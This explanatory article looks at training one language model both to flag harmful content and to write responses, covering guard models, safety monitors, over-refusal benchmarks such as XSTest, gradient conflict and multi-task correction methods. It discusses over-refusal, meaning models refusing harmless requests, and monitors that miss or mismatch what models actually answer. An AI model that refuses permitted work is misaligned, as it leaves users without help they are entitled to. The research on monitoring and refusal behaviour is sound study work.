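# What happens when one model is trained both to flag harm and to respond

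## Two safety jobs and the ways one model can do both

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants run on these models, and keeping an assistant safe involves two jobs. Flagging means judging whether a user's message or a model's reply is harmful and labeling or scoring it. Responding means writing the answer the user sees, including a refusal when one is needed. Many companies use a chat model to respond and a separate guard model, trained only to flag, to check what goes in or what comes out. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces one such guard, operators can use a guard's verdict on an incoming message to block the message, log it, route it elsewhere or pass it on for review.

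Running two models costs more than running one, and both jobs seem to use the same knowledge of what makes a text harmful. Some developers have therefore trained one set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to do both. Training on examples of each job might improve the other. It might also make one or both worse, and few experiments have directly tested whether it does.

### Killing a process and killing a person

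*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 200 harmful prompts made by slightly editing the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, became "kill a person". A model doing both jobs should flag the first request as harmless and explain how to stop the program, but flag the second as harmful and refuse it.

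Röttger and colleagues sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model objects but answers anyway, for example by calling killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggesting ways to do it. Refusing the Python request, fully or partially, is over-refusal. The matching mistake in flagging is over-flagging, which means labelling harmless content as harmful.

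A model's flag and its response can disagree. A model could label the Python request harmless and still refuse it. With harmful requests, the model often flags the harm but answers anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examined a detector that reads a chat model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text. The detector correctly flagged 45 harmful prompts that Llama-3-8B went on to answer, 218 that Gemma-3-12B answered and 143 that Qwen3-8B answered. (Software counted a reply as an answer when it found no refusal phrase, so some of those replies may not have fully complied.) In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran seven detectors alongside a chat model and found that they flagged some requests the model answered and missed some it refused.

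A user whose harmless question goes unanswered may not know whether the provider's classifier blocked it or the model refused to answer. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied nine commercial models and logged classifier blocks separately from the models' own refusals.

A test of responding needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model can avoid all harm by refusing everything, which makes it useless, or get full marks on the harmless half of XSTest by answering everything. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal, a result that *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites. This compares finished models and doesn't establish the cause, but it is reason enough not to count a rise in refusals as better responding. By August 2026, the six models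 that Jordan screened had nearly saturated the classic over-refusal suites, so a new experiment would need harder pairs than the Python one.

### Training a model to write and training it to flag

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token. For a user's message x and a desired answer y, the training loss is

L_respond = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each weight the direction that would raise the loss, and moves the weight a small step the opposite way. If an example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, this procedure makes the refusal more probable. Chat models typically go through preference training as well, which favours answers that human raters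 prefer. Its loss is different, but it moves the same weights.

A developer can make such a network flag harm by adding a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the activations into a harm score. The head's training loss is L_flag = −log P(correct label). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of its guard whose head scores a reply token by token, so an operator can cut the reply off midway.

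The other common method keeps the network's structure and trains it to write its label as text. The historical example is *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which started from Llama2-7b, a general language model from Meta, and trained it on one fixed kind of instruction. The instruction lists numbered categories of harm, shows a conversation and asks for an assessment of either the user's messages or the assistant's, so a change of wording switches the model between the two tasks. The output must begin with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and after "unsafe" a second line names the violated categories. This opening word is the verdict token, and its probability serves as the score. The data set was small, with 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of them held back for testing. Training lasted 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

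*HaloGuard 1.0* ranks this design among the most widely used for open guard models. A model built this way can learn to flag harm without learning to respond safely. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard, which had no safety training for chat, may write unsafe text if someone uses it as a chat model.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guard trained to predict a one-word target can rely on the most telling fragments of a text and neglect the rest. The paper's guard instead scores the text under each label and picks the label that explains the text better, so every token in the text contributes to training.

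A model can also flag harm inside its response. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a previously unused token from its vocabulary whenever its own answer turns harmful. The training loss rewards the model for producing this flag in harmful answers and penalises drift from the original model, both in the text after the flag and on harmless conversations. The provider monitors the flag's probability and filters the token out before the user sees the text. For Llama 3.2 3B, one of their three models, they treated a probability above 0.001 as an alarm.

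### How much the two skills can share

Separate models share no weights, so training the guard cannot damage the chat model, but the operator has to run a second model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the guard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights training leaves alone. It can flag harm with little extra computation and without changing the model's responses. *PGuard* (2026) argues for reusing activations this way when replies stream to the user word by word, because a separate guard would have to run repeatedly as the text grows. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a middle course, retraining only the last layer for flagging, as a branch off the main model,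 and leaving the production model unchanged.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that an operator can attach or remove. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the red-flag skill in one and attached it to a model after harmful fine-tuning had removed the model's safety training. While the adapter is attached, it changes the computation that produces the answer as well as the flag, so learning to flag can also affect the responses.

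In a jointly trained model, both tasks update the backbone, the layers they share before any task-specific part. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) presents an early example, in which one head on the backbone predicts the next token and another classifies it as desirable or not. Training alternated between batches of ordinary text and batches of labelled text, and each batch adjusted the whole network. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes two later models with a similar pair of outputs, SafeQwen2.5-VL and SafeLLaVA, which answer questions about images while a built-in classifier sorts unsafe images into 20 categories.

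The most complete form of sharing has no separate head. One model writes both the flag and the answer as text. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), the model first plans an answer and checks whether it is safe, and the user sees only the text after the check. When asked how to kill a Python process, it concludes that the plan is safe and then gives the commands. Given the same request, the model in *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) inserts "SAFE" marks throughout its reasoning.

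Cunningham and colleagues decided against training the main model to classify because they expected side effects on its performance, less freedom to patch the classifier, and a more complicated training process. They did not run an experiment to measure the side effects.

### The joint loss

Joint training updates the same weights on both kinds of data in one run. In its simplest form it minimises

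L = L_respond + γ L_flag,

where γ is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much flagging counts. Arora and colleagues used this form. The gradient on each shared weight is then the responding gradient plus γ times the flagging gradient. Suppose that for some weight these are 0.2 and −0.1. With γ = 1 the sum is 0.1, and the weight still moves in the direction that improves responding, half as far as before. With γ = 2 it stays put. With γ = 4 the sum is −0.2 and the step makes responding worse. At γ = 0 flagging has no influence at all.

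A developer can set γ implicitly. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) set each task's weight through its share of each training batch, which on average gives the same loss as explicit weights. A model that learns both jobs from one mixed set of text therefore has an effective γ, set by the mixture.

### Measuring a flag

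Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks a decision threshold above which an item counts as harmful. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items above it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Karne set every detector to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts before comparing their recall.

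Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 messages are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the harmful ones and also flags 999 harmless ones.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use, it can stay high while recall at a strict threshold drops, as Karne found. Cunningham and colleagues preferred a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Calibration measures how closely a detector's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If joint training lowered all of a guard's scores by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but the guard would miss more harmful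 items at the old threshold.

### What would show that one skill costs the other

Negative transfer occurs when a jointly trained model performs worse on a task than a matched model trained on that task alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, observed that researchers usually described it only informally, and proposed a formal definition. In a later version, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, subtract the score of the model trained on the task alone from the joint model's score. A negative result is weak negative transfer if another γ would remove it, and strong negative transfer if no γ above zero would.

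Jiang and colleagues had one target task and a helper task whose score did not matter. Both scores matter for flagging and responding, so the subtraction has to be done twice, once against a flag-only model and once against a respond-only model. A γ that improves flagging may make responding worse. Each joint run gives only one point on the trade-off curve, so it takes runs at several values of γ to find out whether any value keeps both skills intact.

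The single-task models must have the same base model as the joint one and the same data for the task in question, so that only the joint training differs. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set led the guard to pass borderline items that it had previously flagged. A different mix of labels could therefore make a joint model look like a worse guard even if joint training did no damage.

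The joint and single-task models also need equal tuning effort. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three widely spaced learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). The resulting scatter in scores was six to seven times the scatter from rerunning the best setting with new random seeds. A joint model can therefore beat a single-task one, or lose to it, because one was tuned better, whatever the effect of sharing. Each model still needs to be run with several seeds. Reviewers of *SURGELLM* (2026), a study of multi-task text classifiers, judged one seed too few to interpret small differences, and its experiments were rerun with three.

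Many papers compare a jointly trained model with the same model before training, which doesn't show whether learning to respond made it worse at flagging harm. Before fine-tuning, Llama2-7b could not produce "safe" and "unsafe" in the required format, so Inan and colleagues scored it at zero. Almost any training on labelled examples would beat that score, including joint training that left the model considerably worse at flagging harm than training on that job alone.

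In DIRECTOR's results, the apparent benefit of joint training depends on the baseline. An independent classifier judged 61% of the original chat model's replies to toxic prompts safe, against 90% for the joint model. That gap combines the benefit of having labels with the effect of sharing weights. A version with the language model frozen reached 78%, so letting the labels change the shared weights seems to have helped. Ordinary conversation scored about the same in all three. These figures measure the quality of the replies, not how well the classification head detects harm compared with a head trained on the labels alone.

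An experiment outside safety had all the needed controls. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 to detect mental health problems, emotion and sentiment. It compared an unmodified model, models trained on one task, models trained on the tasks in sequence, and a model trained on all the tasks together. The sequentially trained models beat the unmodified one on every task. Joint training improved the output format but caused severe interference between the tasks, which the paper classifies as negative transfer.

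## How the two training goals interfere in shared weights

A little algebra shows when a joint update that improves responding will make flagging worse.

### One step on the shared weights

Let θ stand for the shared weights, g_respond and g_flag for the gradients of the two losses, and η for the learning rate. With γ = 1, a plain gradient step changes the weights by

Δθ = −η (g_respond + g_flag).

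If the step is small, the flagging loss changes by roughly the inner product of g_flag with Δθ. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) Putting in the step gives

ΔL_flag ≈ −η ⟨g_respond + g_flag, g_flag⟩ = −η (‖g_flag‖² + ⟨g_respond, g_flag⟩),

where ‖g‖ is the length, or norm, of a gradient. The squared norm is the progress flagging would have made on its own, and the other term is what the responding data add or take away. The approximation is first-order, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of the step. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use the same approximation to estimate how training on one example changes the loss on another.

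Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the cosine similarity, cos φ, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A conflict always slows learning to flag, but the flagging loss rises only if −cos φ is greater than ‖g_flag‖ / ‖g_respond‖. If the responding gradient is ten times as long as the flagging gradient, a cosine of −0.11 is enough to raise the flagging loss.

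Suppose a model had only two shared weights, with g_respond = (3, 1) and g_flag = (−1, 1). The inner product is −3 + 1 = −2, the norms are √10 and √2, and the cosine is about −0.45. The table shows how each loss changes, to first order, under three weightings.

| Weighting | Combined gradient | Flagging loss | Responding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 2) | unchanged | falls by 8η |
| Responding doubled | (5, 3) | rises by 2η | falls by 18η |
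| Flagging doubled | (1, 3) | falls by 2η | falls by 6η |

The cosine is the same in all three rows. With the flagging gradient doubled, both losses fall despite the conflict. (Projecting the gradients so that they stop opposing each other is a different remedy, which changes their directions.)

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. The change in the flagging loss then depends on the inner product of g_flag with the rescaled step, as Xia and colleagues work out, so the cosine between the raw gradients is only a rough guide to interference.

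### One verdict token against hundreds of response tokens

Doubling the responding gradient creates a mild imbalance compared with others that can arise when training for both goals. If the model flags harm with a verdict token, a flagging example may provide only one token to learn from, while a response provides hundreds.

In a batch of 100 one-token verdicts and 100 responses of 400 tokens each, the verdicts make up 100 of the 40,100 tokens. If the training software averages the loss over all tokens, the verdicts get 0.25% of the weight. If it averages within each example first and then across examples, they get half. Relative to the average loss per response token, γ is 1/400 in the first case and 1 in the second. A developer who switches averaging methods can therefore change γ by a factor of 400 without changing the data or knowingly setting a task weight.

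Developers use both kinds of averaging. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a language model that trained first with the token average and then with the example average, so that long outputs would dominate less. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compared the two for a model that reads text from images and found the example average better on tasks with short responses. But *LongWriter* (2024) reports that the example average gave worse results on tasks with long outputs. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) uses a compromise, weighting each predicted token by one over the square root of the number of predicted tokens in its example. With this weighting, a response in the batch above would count 20 times as much as a verdict.

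Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, measured how diluting the training data affects a flagging task. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to give a one-token verdict on whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. They mixed 3,000 of these examples with 200,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, which came to about 270,000 response tokens for every verdict token. Models trained on the shuffled mixture lost much of the benefit of the flagging data, while training on all the flagging examples first largely preserved it. In the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, multiplying the flagging loss by 125 also reduced the damage.

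The Qwen3 models themselves wrote the responses in that mixture, so they had little to learn from them. Dilution therefore explains the drop in flagging better than conflict does. Someone who ran only the shuffled version could easily have concluded that the two tasks were incompatible.

Equal weights on the losses don't guarantee equal gradients. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm of a token-averaged gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the output's length. A 1,000-token response would therefore have about a third of the gradient norm of a ten-token one, so averaging by example can give short outputs more influence. When Xia and colleagues used inner products of gradients to select training data, short examples dominated the scores and made the selection worse, so they switched to cosines.

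Gradient sizes can also differ between tasks for reasons other than length. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. They sampled every task equally often. The squared gradient norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for other mathematics tasks, although arithmetic was improving least by the second half of training. Neither prompt length nor response length explained the gap. They did not study supervised training, the usual way to teach verdicts, but the result is a reason to measure gradient norms instead of inferring them from token counts.

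### Telling direction, size and capacity apart

A joint model can fall short because the two tasks' gradients point in opposing directions, because one gradient is much larger than the other, or because the network is too small to learn both tasks. The right fix depends on the cause. Projecting gradients won't help if the network is too small, and neither will enlarging the network if the flagging task contributes only 0.25% of the loss.

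The cosine compares the directions of the two tasks' gradients. To estimate it, a researcher saves the model at several points in training and computes each task's average gradient on the shared weights. This needn't take much data. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses up to 200 examples per data set, and on 100 vision-and-language tasks the resulting gradients had an average cosine of 0.85 with gradients computed from 1,000 examples.

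*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found no consistent evidence that gradients from different tasks conflict more than gradients from different examples of the same task. Interpreting the cosine similarity between the flagging and responding gradients therefore requires a baseline, such as the similarity between gradients from two separate batches of flagging examples.

The prompts should match too. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) started with a chemistry data set in which every molecule had labels for all the tasks, then split the molecules so that the tasks shared fewer of them. As the overlap shrank, gradient similarity became a worse guide to how the tasks were related. If the flagging data are attempts to extract bomb recipes and the responding data are cooking questions, a low cosine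 similarity between their gradients may reflect only the difference in subject. A cleaner test would use one set of prompts, each with a harm label and a good answer.

For size, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define a magnitude similarity,

2 ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²),

which is 1 for gradients of equal norm and approaches 0 as they diverge. It is 0.75 for the two-weight example and 0.43 once the responding gradient doubles. A low value shows an imbalance but not that the imbalance did any harm. If training with another γ brings both skills up to the level of the single-task models, the weighting was at fault.

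Researchers can test whether limited capacity causes the interference by training joint and single-task models of several sizes on the same data, with γ tuned at each size. If the performance gap between joint and single-task models closes as the models grow, that suggests capacity is the cause. Counting gradient conflicts would not reveal this. In *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), conflicts became more frequent as a vision model grew, even though its performance on the tasks improved.

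### What gradient measurements have found so far

The best-known evidence that conflict does little harm in language models comes from *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text in six languages, and one with 750 million on English text from six kinds of source, including Wikipedia, books, news and forums. Both models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained from scratch. During training, Li and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients of each pair of languages or sources.

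The cosines started high and declined. They rarely fell below −0.1 between languages, and related languages such as English and German aligned closely. Cosines between the English sources stayed mostly positive. Li and colleagues concluded that conflict is rare in large language models and that developers should take advantage of the alignment by adjusting the data mixture during training.

These results provide little evidence about flagging. Every task in the study was next-token prediction on ordinary text, with the same loss and kind of output. The tasks differed only in language or source, and none involved a harm label, a verdict token or a refusal. The measurements also come from pretraining, when a model is still learning the basics of language that any text can teach. A guard or a chat assistant learns its job in fine-tuning, after most of that common learning is done. The cosines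 also declined over training, so the early alignment may not last.

Even a cosine of −0.1 would be harmful under the imbalances described above. If the responding gradient were 20 times as long as the flagging gradient, the flagging loss would increase to first order.

Tasks with different kinds of output can conflict more. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) studied a model that learned both to answer questions about images and to generate them. After the initial phase of training, the two tasks' gradients mostly conflicted, with an average cosine of −0.13. The first-order formula also predicted changes in one task's loss well, with a correlation of 0.84 between the predicted and actual changes.

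Flagging and responding lie somewhere between these cases. Both produce text, often about the same prompts, but flagging produces a one-word judgment while responding produces paragraphs. No one seems to have published a measurement of the cosine between their gradients. Measuring it on a few hundred prompts that have both labels and answers would take little compute.

### Why one step does not settle the outcome

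Even if that measurement gave a clearly negative cosine, the finished model might still perform as well as models trained on only one of the tasks. The formula describes one small step, but training takes thousands, and the gradients change along the way. A step that makes the model worse at flagging can also move the weights to a region where later steps improve both skills.

Yu and colleagues, who designed a method to remove conflict between gradients, say that conflict is not harmful by itself, but they expect damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient norms and with high curvature, meaning that the slope of the loss changes quickly over a step. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. *Can Optimization Trajectories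 Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) likewise found that the effect of conflict on the training loss could not by itself explain which tasks improved or got worse. Conflict did accompany other changes in training, including a sharper loss surface, so it may matter in ways that the first-order formula leaves out.

Even when the flagging and responding gradients point in the same direction, a training step can make flagging worse. Suppose a single weight θ = 1 has a flagging loss of θ²/2, so the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. If the responding gradient is 30, the cosine between the two gradients is exactly 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the combined step moves the weight by −3.1, to −2.1, and the flagging loss rises to about 2.2 because the responding gradient carried the weight far past the point where flagging was best. Aligned gradients also don't add capacity, and gradients that align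 on average over many prompts can still oppose each other on the few borderline prompts that matter most.

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found interference between tasks in a less artificial setting. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or code, and compared the total weight change from each task. With supervised fine-tuning, these changes overlapped strongly, with cosines mostly between 0.1 and 1, though the changes for mathematics and code pointed in opposite directions. Yet training on one task lowered accuracy on the others by 5.1 points on average, so broadly similar weight changes evidently didn't mean the model was learning a shared skill. With reinforcement learning, the changes were much smaller and almost orthogonal, and accuracy on the other tasks rose by 2.3 points.

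When Zhu and colleagues mixed all four data sets in one supervised run, the resulting model improved on the original at every task. Compared with the models trained on a single task, it was level in mathematics and code and a point lower in logic. Science showed negative transfer, with the mixed model scoring 38.9% against 43.5% for the model trained on science alone.

### Mixing classification with writing

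Experiments on the finished skills are more informative than cosines, and several have combined a form of classification with a form of writing. In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5, a Google text-to-text model, on pairs of task families in equal shares. Their classification family was loosely related to harm flagging because it included Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

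Training one model on both classification and dialogue improved dialogue slightly and lowered classification by at most 0.4 points. Classification scored 77.10 in the joint model, compared with 77.14 when trained alone on the same amount of classification data and 77.47 when trained alone with the same total amount of training. Dialogue scored 40.16 in the joint model, compared with 38.56 and 39.76 in the corresponding models trained alone. Each score averages three data sets, so it could hide a larger change on toxicity. Other pairs of task families did worse. When total training was equal, 38 of the 56 scores from mixed families were lower than those of the same family trained alone, and summarization harmed the families it was paired with most.

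Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, also used T5 and averaged results over three random seeds. In their mixture of nine tasks, with all answers written as text, joint training hurt writing but not classification. Compared with separate training, sentiment classification rose from 89.7 to 90.3, while translation fell from 23.7 to 22.4 and summarization from 40.2 to 39.5. The pattern was much the same when each task had its own output head, so replacing a verdict token with a classification head may not prevent interference in the layers underneath.

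Larger and newer models can combine two quite different goals without doing visibly worse at either. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to write and to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning for search or sorting. The joint model scored 66.8 on embedding tasks, the same as an embedding-only model, and 55.5 on writing tasks, against 55.2 for a writing-only model. Each goal had its own loss and batch size, which avoided the token-count problem, but the joint model used more computation per step.

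*Think Then Embed* (2025) was less successful with a similar combination in a 2-billion-parameter model that also handles images. Adding a text-generation loss made the embeddings worse, and giving the embedding loss more weight recovered only part of the lost quality. The paper conjectures that the gradients conflicted, but also suggests that the last layer of a model built to predict words may be a poor source of embeddings. It doesn't measure the gradients or test other model sizes, so the result fits either explanation.

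Martin and Roger come closest to the safety case, and they ran tests in both directions. After training on 42,000 examples of flagging requests for help with cyberattacks, a Qwen3 model scored almost the same as before on a test of following instructions (0.856 against 0.854) and a test of general knowledge and reasoning (0.596 against 0.595). Neither test measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests or has begun to refuse harmless ones.

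In the other direction, learning to respond reduced a flagging error. A model trained only to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation when the instruction asked only about cyberattacks. Later training on ordinary instructions largely corrected this but made the model slightly worse at the original flagging task.

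## Methods that correct conflicting gradients

When the flagging and responding gradients conflict, a developer can pick a different γ and keep it fixed for the whole run. Researchers have also designed methods that change the update at every step, and some now use them to protect a chat model's refusals.

### Projecting each gradient away from the other

Yu and colleagues proposed the best-known of these methods, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"). With two tasks, a training step goes like this:

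1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. Take the inner product of the two. If it is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
3. If it is negative, remove from each gradient the part that points against the other.
4. Add the two results and pass the sum to the optimizer, for example Adam.

For the responding gradient, step 3 is

g′_respond = g_respond − (⟨g_respond, g_flag⟩ / ‖g_flag‖²) g_flag,

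and the formula for flagging swaps the two tasks. The projected gradient is at right angles to the other task's original gradient, so a small step along it leaves the other task's loss unchanged. With three or more tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection against each of the others in random order.

In the two-weight example, with g_respond = (3, 1) and g_flag = (−1, 1), the projections are

g′_respond = (3, 1) − (−2/2)(−1, 1) = (2, 2),

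g′_flag = (−1, 1) − (−2/10)(3, 1) = (−0.4, 1.2),

and they add up to (1.6, 3.2). The plain sum left the flagging loss unchanged to first order. This step lowers it by 1.6η, and the responding loss still falls by 8η.

In general, each task keeps a fraction 1 − cos² φ of the progress it would make from a step on its own gradient. Here that is 80%, so flagging gets 1.6η of a possible 2η and responding gets 8η of a possible 10η. To first order, neither loss can rise, although Adam's rescaling of the step weakens that guarantee. If the cosine is exactly −1, both projected gradients are zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because gradients from random batches are noisy.

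PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict. If one-token verdicts produce a tiny gradient at right angles to a large gradient from responding, PCGrad leaves both unchanged, and the model is still slow to learn to flag harm.

Yu and colleagues also proved that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one plain step under certain conditions. The cosine must be no higher than minus the magnitude similarity, the loss must curve sharply enough, and the learning rate must be large enough. The example fails the first condition but meets it once the responding gradient doubles. (These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so PCGrad may help without them.)

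PCGrad's strongest results came from simulated robot arms. A network trained with it learned all ten tasks in the Meta-World benchmark, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. Versions of PCGrad that changed only the gradient's direction, or only its length, did worse than the full method.

### Balancing sizes and limiting the worst loss

An earlier method, *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017), changes only the sizes of the gradients. It gives each task a loss weight and adjusts the weights during training. The target size for a task's gradient is the average size across tasks, multiplied by a factor that is larger for tasks whose loss has fallen less than the others'. An exponent α sets how strongly this factor counts, and at α = 0 the method aims for gradients of equal size. GradNorm can therefore correct an imbalance caused by short verdicts even when the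 gradients don't conflict.

CAGrad, short for "conflict-averse gradient descent", starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for an update that is better for whichever task would gain least. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, choose the update d that solves

max over d of min over i of ⟨g_i, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c ‖g₀‖.

The number c sets how far the update may differ from the average gradient. At c = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent. Liu and colleagues proved that for c below 1, it converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where that loss has no slope. PCGrad can stop at other points, depending on where training began.

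The table applies all three methods to the two-weight example. For GradNorm, it shows the weights the method would converge to if these gradients stayed the same. For CAGrad, it doubles the update because CAGrad uses an average and the other methods use a sum.

| Method | Weight on responding | Weight on flagging | Fall in flagging loss | Fall in responding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8η |
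| PCGrad | 1.2 | 2 | 1.6η | 8η |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 1.5η | 3.4η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2η | 6η |

Every row, including PCGrad's, is a weighted sum of the two original gradients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues proved that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the task losses at each step (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). The three methods weight flagging about 1.7, 2.2 and 2 times as heavily as responding. Any fixed γ between 1 and 5 would also have lowered both losses here. Unlike a fixed γ, the methods recompute the weights during training, but it isn't obvious that this helps.

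### Splitting off the layers that conflict most

*Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the network instead of the update. It first trains the shared network for a while and computes the cosine between task gradients in each layer. It then gives each task its own copy of the layers with the most severe conflicts and trains the new network from scratch.

A pilot study on image tasks measured how often the tasks' raw gradients conflicted during training with various methods. Compared with plain joint training, PCGrad barely changed the number of conflicts beyond a small threshold. The count fell by 3.7%, 3.4% and 0.9% on three data sets and rose by 0.9% on a fourth. CAGrad's results ranged from 7.4% fewer conflicts to 1.9% more. These two methods change the step that the model takes but leave the tasks and the shared layers the same, so new conflicts arise at the next step. Recon removed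 between 57% and 84% of the conflicts.

Fewer conflicts did not guarantee a better model, though. On a data set of overlaid clothing and digit images, giving each task its own copy of randomly chosen parameters cut conflicts by 40%, but networks modified this way were less accurate than Recon's. The pilot study therefore shows that surgery doesn't remove the source of conflict, but not that surgery doesn't work.

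Recon's best results were on street scenes, where one network labelled objects and estimated depth. Plain joint training raised the relative depth error to 116.0, from 30.0 for a depth-only network. Recon reduced it to 43.2 with a network 14% larger, and labelling accuracy hardly changed.

### What the corrections cost

Plain joint training needs one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) per step and stores one gradient. PCGrad needs a separate backward pass and stored gradient for each task. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, storing a second gradient takes another 14 GB. If the developer trains only a small adapter, the extra memory is negligible.

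The extra time depends on the number of tasks and the design of the network. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than the plain sum on a data set with 40 tasks, but only 30% slower on one with two tasks. Xin and colleagues found that training a two-language translation model slowed from about 12 steps per second to 5 when they needed separate gradients.

CAGrad also needs a backward pass for each task, and it solves a small optimization problem with one variable per task. Liu and colleagues sped it up by computing separate gradients for only some of the tasks at each step, which made it twice as fast as PCGrad on ten robot tasks and five times as fast on fifty. This saves nothing when the only tasks are flagging and responding. GradNorm needs less computation because it usually compares gradients only at the last shared layer, and it added about 5% to training time on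 a data set of indoor scenes.

Recon's main drawback is that it makes the model larger, with the extra layers adding between 0.5% and 57% to its size. The developer also has to train twice, although the first run can stop after a quarter of the steps. In a model that both flags and responds, the two tasks' activations differ once they pass through different copies of a layer, so every later layer has to run once for each task, including the layers they still share.

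### The case for fixed weights

Two groups argued in 2022 that simpler training works as well as specialised methods. Kurin and colleagues tested an unweighted sum of the losses, combined with standard regularization to limit overfitting, such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping. They compared it with PCGrad and four other specialised methods on three image data sets and on Meta-World. They tuned the regularization for every method, chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data. No method consistently beat the unweighted sum.

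Yu and colleagues had found a large advantage for PCGrad on the ten robot tasks. After Kurin and colleagues stabilized training, partly by changing how they normalized rewards, the plain sum did about as well. On fifty tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, and a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. They argue that the specialised methods act as regularizers. Without other regularization, those methods delayed overfitting much as weight decay does.

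Xin and colleagues instead tried a range of fixed weights. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, varied French's share of the data from 10% to 90%, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The results for PCGrad, GradNorm and three other methods all fell on the curve formed by the fixed weights. In most runs these methods barely changed their weights during training, so they were in effect using fixed weights.

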